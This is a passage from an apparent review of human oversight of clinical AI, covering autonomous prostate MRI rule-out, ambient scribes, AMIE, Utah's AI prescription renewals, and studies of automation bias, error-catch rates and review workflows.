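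The prostate MRI tool in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* removes the radiologist from some cases. The example comes from a legal analysis that collected no clinical data, so it shows how such a service could work, not how well it does. It would run as follows:

1. A radiographer takes the scan, and the software combines it with clinical information about the patient.
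2. The software sorts the patient into one of three groups: confidently negative, uncertainly negative, or likely to have clinically significant cancer.
3. Radiologists read the scans in the last two groups. For the confident negatives, the software's output becomes the final diagnosis.
4. The patient's urologist receives the result and decides with him what to do next.
5. Radiologists later read a random sample of the confident negatives, while urologists and pathologists report cancers that the software missed.

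When the software is confident that a scan is negative, the radiologist does not approve the result before it takes effect and cannot stop it in real time. The radiographer can still send a poor scan for manual reading, and the hospital can limit which scans the software may rule out, or suspend rule-out entirely, for instance if the software starts missing cancers on one type of scanner.

The case against having an expert read every scan is that it would defeat the purpose of the tool. The analysis cites an estimate that AI triage of prostate scans could cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%. According to the analysis, clinicians may also struggle to stay vigilant under pressure to work quickly, and giving the task to less experienced staff may create new risks. These are good reasons not to rely on routine review, provided the software rules out cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists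 do. A hospital would need to confirm this locally, because the share of negative results that are correct depends partly on how common cancer is among its patients.

Reading a random sample of scans cannot replace reading every patient's scan. Suppose the software rules out cancer in 1,000 men, ten of whom have it. If radiologists read a random 5% of those scans, each of the ten has a one in 20 chance of having his scan read, and the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 40%. A larger sample, or several months of data, would reveal more about the software but would still leave most men's scans unread.

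The urologist is best placed to ask whether the result fits the patient. A man with rising PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease, and a father who died of prostate cancer may reasonably want a biopsy despite a negative scan. The design allows someone to send such a case to a radiologist when new information raises suspicion. But the urologist needs to know that no human has read the scan, or she may mistake the result for a colleague's opinion.

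### A note that the doctor signs after the visit

When a doctor uses an ambient scribe, she usually makes the main clinical decisions before the software produces any output. She tells the patient that software is recording, they talk, and they agree on a treatment. The software then drafts the note. The doctor corrects and signs it, often after the patient has left, and other clinicians later rely on it.

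A note enters the record only after the clinician signs it. If the clinic set unsigned notes to enter automatically after two days, she would be on the loop rather than in it, and during a busy week unchecked notes would enter the record instead of waiting for her review. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want the clinician to remain the author of the record.

The doctor has already asked during the visit, without the software, whether the treatment suits the patient. The doctor still has to check that the draft note records what the patient meant. If a patient says she skips her tablets because they make her dizzy and the draft reads "poor adherence", it is accurate but omits the reason, which the next doctor will need. The patient is the person most likely to notice the omission, but she has gone home by the time the note is checked. Reading her a short summary before she leaves would let her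 correct it.

### Advice that a physician approves later

Google's AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that withholds individual medical advice until a physician approves it:

1. The patient describes the problem in a text chat. A second AI agent checks every reply for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary.
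2. AMIE summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to confirm it.
3. It drafts a clinical note, with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient.
4. A physician reviews the transcript, note and message on one screen, edits them, and either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors, physicians approved the message 93.3% of the time, with or without edits. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

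Vedadi and colleagues call this "asynchronous oversight" because the physician works after the chat. In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician is a gate for the advice, since none should go out without her authorisation. She cannot control the interview because it has already ended.

The physician reviews the transcript after the interview has ended, so she sees only the answers to questions that AMIE asked. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either group of human interviewers (40.0% and 51.7%), and even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. A physician who notices a missing question needs the patient to answer it, but physicians interviewed about the set-up said it did not give them enough flexibility to contact the patient directly or escalate care. They could judge whether a plan was medically sensible, but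 would know little about what the patient wanted unless AMIE had asked.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a different arrangement with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and AMIE itself told them about possible diagnoses. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician corrected any errors with the patient.

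The supervising physicians stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations. They spoke up on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Constant physician supervision is practical in a trial but would be expensive in routine care.

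The appointment offered the best opportunity to ask what suited the patient. Clinicians were supposed to have AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported having no chance to review them. Researchers had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. Clinicians who had not reviewed them could still question the patient, but might not have known which diagnoses AMIE had suggested.

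### When no clinician sees the output

Each of these arrangements could operate without a clinician seeing the individual output. In the table, the provider and hospital are assumed to have otherwise done what Articles 14 and 26 require.

| Arrangement without a clinician's review | Procedural oversight | Clinical version of meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports X-rays by itself | Possible, if people can monitor and correct the system | Fails unless the referring doctor can question the result and weigh it with the patient |
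| Software rules out some prostate cancers | Possible on the same condition | Depends on the urologist doing the same |
| Scribe's notes enter the record unsigned | Article 14 may not apply, if the scribe only documents | The doctor has judged the treatment, but is no longer the author of the record |
| Chatbot sends treatment advice directly | Possible, if people can monitor and correct the system | Fails, because no clinician judges the advice with the patient |

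Article 14's power to override an output "in any particular situation" is the main obstacle to releasing results that no human has read. If the patient is the first person to learn of a result, the overseer has that power only in theory. A regulator could ask for a short delay before release or an easy way to reopen a case. It could also accept that the duty to match oversight to a system's autonomy and risks allows people to supervise the system as a whole rather than each result.

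The GDPR may be stricter. If a negative AI result that no clinician has read ends a man's investigation for cancer, that looks like a decision based solely on automated processing, and a missed cancer would affect him significantly. The hospital might then need his explicit consent or a specific basis in law. The argument that the decision is solely automated is weaker if the urologist makes a real decision about what to do next.

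Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory could allow all four arrangements, provided that the system responds to the relevant reasons and someone who understands it accepts responsibility. Omeljančiuk and colleagues could not easily allow all four, because they hold that only someone inside the encounter can judge whether an output is appropriate. For the prostate scans, the urologist could make that judgement without having read the image, as doctors already do when they rely on a radiologist's report. But Omeljančiuk and colleagues also say that the absence of a mark should not settle the diagnosis by itself, so the urologist would at least need to be able to have a person read the scan.

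In Utah, the company Doctronic has offered autonomous prescription renewals for about 190 medicines since January 2026, at $4 per renewal, under a programme that lets the state waive certain laws. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the plan for reducing human review. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the physicians begin as a gate and become an asynchronous switch, after which only anticipatory control is certain to remain.

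The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but these are the company's own figures. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March, citing side effects and drug interactions. The programme's own oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. By October, Utah had nevertheless expanded to pilots with four companies, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

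If a similar service were a high-risk system in the EU, Article 14 would not necessarily require a doctor to review each renewal. The clinical version of meaningful human control would be harder to satisfy. A doctor judged the medicine suitable when first prescribing it, but a blood pressure tablet that suited a woman at 70 may make her dizzy at 78, and a renewal is an opportunity to find out. The AI could ask about dizziness and refer her to a doctor, which would cover the reasons for referral that its designers anticipated. A pharmacist may also notice a dangerous combination of medicines, but may not know how she is coping with them.

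Some patients who cannot get a quick renewal will go without their medicine. Quick renewals matter most to people who have no car, cannot take time off work or live far from a doctor, and a rule that requires a clinician's judgement for every renewal could leave them worse off. Omeljančiuk and colleagues' standard does not settle how recent that judgement has to be.

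## How well clinicians detect AI errors

Two rates describe how well a clinician reviews AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the clinician changes. Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 of them wrong. If a radiologist corrects 30 of those 50, her catch rate is 60%. If she also changes 19 of the 950 correct readings, her false override rate is 2%. Neither rate means much alone, because a radiologist who accepted every output would have a false override rate of 0% but would catch no errors.

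To measure how often doctors catch AI errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. Good software makes few errors, so many researchers plant some. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones the software makes, and doctors in these experiments usually see far more errors than they would at work.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors fixed them before sending. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty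 draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four.

Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that relied only on a staff survey would have concluded that the tool worked well. The study was small and included doctors from one hospital system and only four errors. The doctors also didn't know the patients, which probably made some mistakes harder to spot than in real practice.

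*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

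The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The gap in first-choice diagnosis accuracy was larger, at 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases with unaltered recommendations. If both groups performed equally well on those cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

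The trial shows that wrong advice misleads trained doctors even when they are free to ignore it. It does not measure how often doctors catch errors, because the score combines several parts of diagnostic reasoning and some participants never looked at the advice. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may have avoided the errors only because they didn't read them. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT did more harm than good. Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool with that error rate.

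An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), found the same problem in radiology. It had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, so even they misclassified most of those mammograms.

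Nobody in that experiment read the same mammograms without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many the readers would have misclassified anyway. This matters when interpreting any measure of how often doctors catch AI errors, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have copied it or made the same mistake independently.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the effect of automation bias from that of case difficulty. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who had conditions that are hard to diagnose. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see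 it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference might be due to automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. A low rate of catching AI errors is therefore partly due to cases that are hard for doctors and AI alike.

### Errors that the software makes by itself

A study can test error detection without planting errors if the software makes enough of its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations, when they could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

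The study's counts are also enough to calculate both rates. The table sorts the 736 decisions by whether CORA was right and whether the physician's first answer was right.

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right** | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right |
| **CORA wrong** | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right | 44 decisions, of which none ended right |

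CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of them, a false override rate of 10%. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not accept CORA's correct one.

How often physicians caught errors depended almost entirely on what they knew beforehand. When CORA's advice was wrong, physicians whose initial answer was right kept it 65% of the time, while those whose initial answer was wrong never corrected it. This suggests that reviewers seldom discover an error by examining the output itself, and mostly notice that it conflicts with something they already believe. However, the setting was closer to an exam than to a clinic, where doctors could order a test or ask a colleague.

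Reviewers of clinical notes check the output against a different kind of knowledge. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than the doctors did with patient messages, probably because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while a fluent but false reply to a patient looks fine until someone opens the medical record. In one simulation in the review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, so careful checking can use up much of the time a scribe is supposed to save.

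*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung disease with and without a very accurate AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were still vulnerable to these errors and lost accuracy by adopting them in 12 observations. That is one in ten of the model's errors, but only about one in 440 of all observations because the model was so rarely wrong.

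AI Consult is a language model in the electronic record that reviews clinicians' notes and points out possible mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). These recommendations reached the final clinical documentation in 67 of the encounters, and clinicians kept them out in the other 48 (42%).

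This is the closest thing to a catch rate from routine care, but it has two weaknesses. Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters, so they may have kept some harmful advice out of the record by ignoring the tool rather than by recognising that the advice was bad. Also, harmful recommendations that did enter the record may not have been carried out.

### When the clinician and the software are both wrong

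Rosenbacke and colleagues call it false confirmation when a wrong AI output agrees with a wrong clinician. Suppose a doctor mistakes a child's bacterial ear infection for a viral one, and the software also suggests a virus. The agreement reduces the doubt she had. No disagreement prompts her to look again, and a log of overrides would show nothing unusual.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that Rosenbacke and colleagues demonstrated false confirmation empirically and estimated that it occurs in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions. However, *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), the article they cite, attributes this range to simulations. It also says in its abstract that false confirmation errors decrease diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%". That wording is probably a slip, since it would mean that doctors using AI were wrong in at least 70% of cases. Either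 way, the range describes what could happen under assumed levels of accuracy, not how often false confirmation was observed in real decisions.

If a doctor is wrong in 20% of cases, the software is wrong in 25%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 5% of cases (0.20 × 0.25). For unrelated errors to coincide in 30% of cases, a doctor and software with equal error rates would each have to be wrong about 55% of the time.

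Human and AI errors are correlated, though, because some cases are hard for both. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians were initially wrong in 29% of decisions and CORA in 12.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Both were wrong in 44, or 6% of all decisions. In some of those 44, the physician and CORA may have given different wrong answers, which would not count as false confirmation. The rate of false confirmation in this study was therefore near or below the bottom of the simulated range.

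In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI that gave explanations. They made 330 diagnoses. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, the physicians appeared to trust it blindly, and these cases accounted for more than two thirds of all errors. That share may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered only 11 physicians and one condition.

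He also reanalysed 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma by 109 clinicians. The AI's advice had led clinicians to correct many mistakes but also to abandon correct diagnoses, which cancelled out most of the improvement. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians, whereas Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite, so experience is not a dependable safeguard.

In a false confirmation, the doctor was wrong before she consulted the software, so it would be unfair to blame the software for every such case. The harm comes when she or the hospital treats agreement as a reason to stop checking. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel propose stopping at agreement. They would use AI as a second opinion and call in another doctor only if it clearly disagreed with the first. Jongsma and Sand would ask for a second human opinion whatever the AI concluded. This costs much more, but Kempt and Nagel's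 approach could not catch an error that doctor and software share. A hospital could reduce the cost by limiting second readings of agreed cases to a random sample, or to those where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### What helps clinicians notice errors

The evidence that explanations help doctors spot flaws in an AI's reasoning is disappointing. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy on written cases by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations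 contained errors.

Citations had a similar effect on CORA's users, who rated whether each source supported the answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians accepted the correction 77% of the time with a supportive citation and 34% without one. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 35% of the time with a supportive citation and 92% without one, though this comparison rests on only 48 decisions. Supportive citations were also not assigned at random, and a physician who already found an answer plausible may have been readier to see support in its sources. Still, the pattern fits the other studies' finding that explanations make an answer more convincing, which helps only when the answer is right.

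Confidence displays did better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light confidence rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

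The ratings were averaged scores from three other language models, so a red light meant that those models had scored this particular answer as doubtful. This is more like giving the doctor a second reviewer than making the doctor more vigilant, and it may work less well outside an experiment. When a researcher inserts an error into one model's answer, there is no particular reason for the other three to share it. But when models fail because a case is unusual or the record is misleading, they may all fail together, and the light may be green. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

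Reading the image before seeing the AI's output is a less demanding measure, recommended by both Rosenbacke and colleagues and Pesapane, whose work on mammography appears in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the proposed workflow, a radiologist would read the image unaided and record her impression before the AI's marks appear. She would also train on the software's common failures, using cases where humans and AI disagreed.

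An unaided first reading gives the radiologist her own view to defend and leaves a record of it. But the physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they caught only a third of its errors. Those in Rosenbacke's experiment did the same and were still misled by false confirmation. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Reading first therefore seems worthwhile mainly for clinicians who are good at the task, since it protects only judgements that are already correct.

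Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the trials so far do not show that this awareness reduces the bias. The most direct evidence comes from Qazi and colleagues' first trial. All the physicians in it had 20 hours of training on language models, including how to question their output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores substantially. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect somewhat without eliminating it.

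Empirical research on automation bias in early medical training is limited, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which pilots a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by work with a chatbot, for second-year medical students. In classification tasks outside medicine, a general warning about AI errors has made people less likely to absorb the system's bias, but those with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

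A provider could satisfy Article 14(4)(b) with a paragraph in the manual and a reminder on the screen, yet clinicians might still miss wrong outputs as often as before. Warnings about a specific output seem more promising than general ones.

### Rejecting an output and correcting it

Noticing an error is not always enough, particularly with agentic systems that go on to make further decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases, including real admissions from a Chinese and an American hospital. AI systems chose tests and treatment at each stage using only the information available at the time, and clinicians rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm.

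A supervisor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would have missed many unsafe decisions. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on these cases, the figure was 35%. The most common failure was omitting something urgent. Human doctors might also have made unsafe decisions, but Chen and colleagues did not rate doctors' decisions on the same scale.

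The researchers then took 150 cases at the point of the AI's first error and compared different responses. In one, the system learned only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it received a correction that described the problem, the right action and the reason for it. The results differed greatly:

| Outcome | After a bare rejection | After a correction with reasons |
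|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Its next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection did not identify the error, and the system usually failed to find it. The correction worked much better but led to more new problems. Chen and colleagues suspect that the system kept using the correction after new test results had made it out of date. For example, correct advice to withhold a drug because of a patient's kidney function could be wrong two days later. A clinician who corrects an agentic system therefore needs to check on it again.

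The experiment identified the errors and supplied the corrections, so it shows what clinicians could achieve by intervening once they had noticed an error, but not whether they would notice it. Article 14(4)(d)'s power to override an output covers both rejecting and correcting it, although rejection alone left three quarters of the errors in place. The difference matters little for a program that reads one scan and stops, because the radiologist writes the report herself.

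Chen and colleagues also found that clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged whether each of the same 50 AI errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A catch rate is easy to define when a multiple-choice question has one right answer, but for decisions about treatment or discharge it depends on whose judgement the researchers use as the standard.

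### Whether clinicians should have the last word

Doctors can miss many of an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it, and in several trials they did better. CORA's users improved, and the Spanish family doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without it. The Spanish study has ties to the assistant's manufacturer, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, although doctors would do so in practice.

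Results from live care are also encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to Kenyan clinics. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers work for the company that runs the clinics, local government and OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, the tool improved the quality of decisions and documentation among more than 9,600 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better decisions may have made little difference to patients who would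 have recovered anyway.

Comparisons in which the AI did better without the doctor pose a harder challenge to human review. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases did not score significantly higher than those with conventional resources. According to the medical reference company Epocrates, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92%, against 76% for the physicians who used it. In Goh and colleagues' later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 did improve physicians' scores, but *AI Consilium* notes that physicians using GPT-4 again did not automatically beat the model alone. Counts from Chanda and colleagues' study show that the physicians would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6% if they had always accepted CORA's answer.

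Epocrates also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, many outside medicine, in which humans worked with AI. Adding AI helped when the human was better than the model, but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

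One reason is that people tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. This distrust can coexist with automation bias. CORA's users abandoned 17 correct answers for its wrong ones and kept 61 wrong answers when it had offered the right one. More scepticism would have reduced the first number and probably raised the second. The aim should be to help doctors tell good advice from bad, since making them more or less trusting in general only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

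These comparisons cover a narrow set of tasks, mostly written cases or exam questions for which someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. A model that does well on these might do worse if it had to decide what to ask or recognise that a patient was playing down her symptoms. According to the argument that Epocrates summarises, radiology is an exception where human and AI still work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. GPT-4's successors are considerably stronger, so doctors' changes probably make the result worse on more tasks now than at the time of those trials. The number of such tasks may grow faster if doctors who rely on AI lose some of their own skill.

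On questions of fact, the evidence does not support giving clinicians the final say in every task. Where a tool has proved more accurate than doctors working with it, a doctor who overrides its diagnosis should be able to give a specific reason, such as an unrecorded symptom or a poor-quality scan.

None of these trials tested overrides based on what the patient wants. Each scored answers against a correct diagnosis or an expert's view of good care, and because the patients were simulated, none could measure whether patients were satisfied with the result. Under this scoring, respecting the 84-year-old's informed refusal of an anticoagulant would count as a false override. To find out whether clinicians fit care to patients, researchers would need to ask patients what they want and check whether decisions change with their answers.

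## What lets clinicians act on disagreement with AI

Rejecting an AI output usually takes more work than accepting it. A radiologist who doubts a mark the AI made on a scan has to look again, and perhaps call a colleague or ask for another image, while other patients wait. Whether she does so depends on how much time she has, how the software is set up, what her hospital rewards and whom she can ask. Fear of blame can also influence her.

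### Time to review

If a clinician has to review 100 AI outputs in a day, the work takes five hours at three minutes each, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. A manager who sets aside only 50 minutes therefore limits how closely the clinician can check each output.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, measured reading times in Germany's breast screening programme. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag, and 99 seconds for those the software classified as highly suspicious. A time budget should use means rather than medians, because a few hard cases take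 minutes. The means were 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the rest, so 100 examinations in the same mix would take about 84 minutes.

A radiologist who reads four images in sixteen seconds is not necessarily being careless. Most screening mammograms are normal, the tagged ones are probably the easy ones, and a second radiologist reads every examination. But the researchers could not measure reading times without the AI viewer, so it is unclear whether the tag made radiologists hurry.

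Clinicians need time to review AI-drafted replies to patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital as they answered 919 messages. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the AI's wording took a median of 153 seconds per reply, and those who started from a blank page took 157. The drafts reduced typing, but clinicians spent 19 seconds longer reading before they began to write. A US study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, also found that AI drafts increased reading time and did not shorten reply time. A hospital that gives doctors less time to answer messages because AI drafts the replies may therefore be cutting their time for review.

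Cytology screeners, who search smears for abnormal cells, missed abnormalities more often when they had less time to review each slide, according to research by Elsheikh and colleagues cited in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*. When screening time fell from 5 minutes per slide to 3.7, the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

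Time pressure can also make clinicians rely more on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Half of the estimates had a time limit. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong AI one in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did increase their reliance on the AI, and their errors became larger. However, the AI also made up for some of the accuracy they lost under time pressure when working alone. Pathologists under time pressure may therefore be more accurate with AI than without it, but worse at checking it than when they have more time.

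### Defaults and the duty to give a reason

The Dutch hospital made accepting and rejecting a draft about equally easy. Clinicians saw the patient's message and the AI's draft, then chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They could not send a draft without reviewing it. They chose the blank reply 42% of the time, and kept more than a tenth of the AI's wording in only a quarter of all messages. The hospital did not compare this with a version that filled in the draft automatically, so the design may not explain why clinicians rejected so many drafts. Some drafts may have been unhelpful.

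The German software shows a "normal" tag in the worklist before the radiologist opens the images, which may encourage her to read quickly. Its safety net works in the opposite direction. If she judges an examination unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software marks the suspicious region and prompts her to accept or reject its suggestion. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected slightly more than half, so the design did not push them into simply agreeing.

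Many systems require clinicians to give a reason only when they disagree, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues oppose as a form of forced automation. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to pick a reason from a list to override the alert, yet they overrode it 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. In 14.4% of all alerts, they chose "will discuss with patient", and the clinical version of meaningful human control requires such discussion.

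Having to give a reason did not stop these doctors from overriding the alert, but it took only one extra click, and a written explanation might deter more people. The hospital can also use the reasons. If doctors keep recording that a patient has already tolerated a drug, the hospital can correct the allergy record and stop the alert. A fairer design could keep asking for reasons for overrides and also ask for them in a random sample of acceptances.

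### Targets, seniority and second opinions

Productivity targets can cancel out the time that software saves. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, Paxton (2010) recalls the American "Pap mills" of the 1980s, some of which paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Machines that preselect parts of a slide later raised productivity, typically by 30 to 50%. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton about rumours that some employers would make screeners stay until they had finished 200 slides, the new legal maximum, though she knew of no employer that did this. Hospitals that use AI also have an incentive to raise workloads, since they can use the saved time for more patients or for closer review.

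Senior clinicians seem more willing to disagree with AI, though not clearly better at it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw the AI's diagnosis. When the diagnoses differed, professors accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When they rejected it, professors ended with the right diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in only 8 of 48.

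These figures reflect confidence and knowledge more than authority, because a resident in such a study does not have to defend a diagnosis to a superior. Authority matters more on a ward. Some doctors who overrode the blood pressure alert commented that the decision belonged to another physician, and an alert achieves little if the person who receives it does not feel entitled to change the treatment.

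A second opinion makes it easier to act on a doubt, because the clinician does not have to settle it alone. In the German programme, if either radiologist finds an examination suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. In the AI group, 8,032 examinations went to a conference even though the software had tagged them as normal, but some of the radiologists involved were not using the AI viewer and could not see the tag. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women examined for further tests, which found 20 cancers.

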